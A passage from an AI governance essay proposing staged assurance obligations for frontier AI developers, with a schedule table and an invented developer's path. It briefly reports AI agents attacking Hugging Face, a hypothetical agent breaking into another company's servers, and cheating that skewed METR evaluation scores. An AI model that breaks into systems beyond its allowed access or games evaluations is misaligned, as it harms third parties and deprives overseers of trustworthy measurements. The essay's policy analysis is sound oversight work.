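A calendar trigger starts each stage on a fixed date, so developers can budget for it and assurers can hire before demand rises. But the date does not change by itself if models become dangerous sooner than lawmakers expected, and a regulator can easily move it, as California's first deadline shows.

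A capability trigger starts a stage when a model can do something dangerous, so it follows the risk more closely. But capabilities are hard to measure. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much depending on how cheating was scored that a trigger based on them would have led to a dispute. Computing power is easier to measure, but Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the amount used in *pre-training*, the first and traditionally largest part of training. Developers now improve models more through later training and by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

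Lawmakers could also compare a model with its competitors. As an illustration, Brundage and colleagues define the most advanced companies as those that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. This comparison adjusts automatically as models improve, but it requires agreement on which model leads.

An incident trigger imposes obligations after harm is proven, when political support is strongest. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and about two months later Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators. Other events contributed to those promises, but the change was much faster than anything in the sustainability timetables. The drawback is that somebody has to suffer harm first. The trigger also gives developers a reason to hide incidents, and if it applied to the whole industry at once, it could overwhelm the few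 qualified assurers.

These triggers work better together. A calendar date can set the latest start for all developers, while a dangerous capability or a serious incident makes the next stage start earlier for the developer concerned.

### An illustrative schedule

No law or published proposal appears to phase in assurance indicators for frontier AI. The schedule below is a new illustration based on the 17 candidate indicators and the precedents above. Its dates and pass marks are judgments and are not based on experiments.

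| | Stage 1: plain facts | Stage 2: checked measures | Stage 3: repeated work and track record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicators added | Selection, fee dependence, publication control, access level, time before release, version match, internal models | Relevant expertise, person-days, requests granted, claims examined, findings, time to fix, omissions | Re-performance, inspection, later incidents |
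| Trigger | July 1, 2027 | Passing the stage 1 test, or January 1, 2029 if sooner | Passing the stage 2 test, or July 1, 2030 if sooner |
| Covered developers | Any that cites an outside examination, plus all that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in any year | Those above the computing and spending thresholds | Those above the thresholds that had a model within three months of the frontier in the past year, or a serious incident in the past two |
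| Who sees the results | The public | The public, except details that would help attackers | The same |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely; developer and assurer each sign | A second party samples contracts, timesheets and access logs | The overseer chooses which examinations a second assurer repeats |
| Penalty | For not filing or for knowingly false statements | Also for careless errors | Also loss of the assurer's licence for seriously deficient work |
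| Test for moving on | Two people using the same records get the same figures in 9 of 10 trial cases | Three independent assurers can cover each main risk, and the overseer has completed ten trial re-performances | None, but the regulator drops indicators that fail to identify good assurance in tests with planted flaws |

A developer would move up a stage within 90 days of a serious incident, or of a finding that its model had a dangerous capability named in the law. No developer could move past stage 2 until the overseer existed. A developer would not drop back from a stage while anyone still used the model that put it there.

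Because of the backstop dates, failing a test can delay a stage but can't cancel it. The law would also have to create and fund the overseer during stage 1. Unlike the EU's plan, the schedule covers fewer companies as it gets more demanding, because deep examinations require the people who are in shortest supply.

Stage 1 includes selection and fee dependence, two of the three indicators that the Gujarat experiment supports. The biggest weakness of this sequence is that the third, re-performance, comes last. The trial repeats in stage 2 would help a little, and a regulator with enough assurers could start the final stage earlier.

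### One developer's path

Marlow is an invented developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $300 million a year on training and earns $700 million in revenue. In September 2027 it releases a new model after an examination by Alder, the invented assurer that spent 15 person-days on its work.

Under stage 1, Marlow and Alder must publish that Marlow chose Alder without considering anyone else, provides 60% of Alder's income and can block Alder's report. They must also publish that Alder had black-box access to the released version for five business days and examined no internal models. An insurer can learn all of this in a minute, but can't learn that Alder examined only two of Marlow's ten safety claims.

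In March 2028, during an internal test, one of Marlow's agents breaks into another company's servers. Marlow reports the incident and has to meet the stage 2 requirements by June, while its competitors may have until January 2029. The second party checks Alder's timesheets and finds that Alder spent five of the 15 person-days on another client. The corrected figures are 10 person-days and 2 claims out of 10, and the insurer refuses to renew Marlow's cover on the same terms.

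For its next model, Marlow hires Birch, which spends 240 person-days and examines seven of ten claims. If Birch works at AAL-2, the cost would be at least $1 million, or 0.14% of Marlow's revenue.

By July 2030 Marlow's best model is two months behind the leader, so stage 3 applies. The overseer picks Birch's latest examination and pays a second assurer to repeat it with the same access. The two assurers agree on six claims but disagree on whether Marlow's safeguards stop the model from helping with biological weapons. The overseer can't tell from this which assurer is right, but the insurer now knows which claim to question.

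Much of this depends on Marlow reporting the break-in. If it had kept quiet, it could have stayed in stage 1 until January 2029, with nobody checking Alder's timesheets. The penalty for hiding an incident would therefore have to be worse for Marlow than moving up a stage early.
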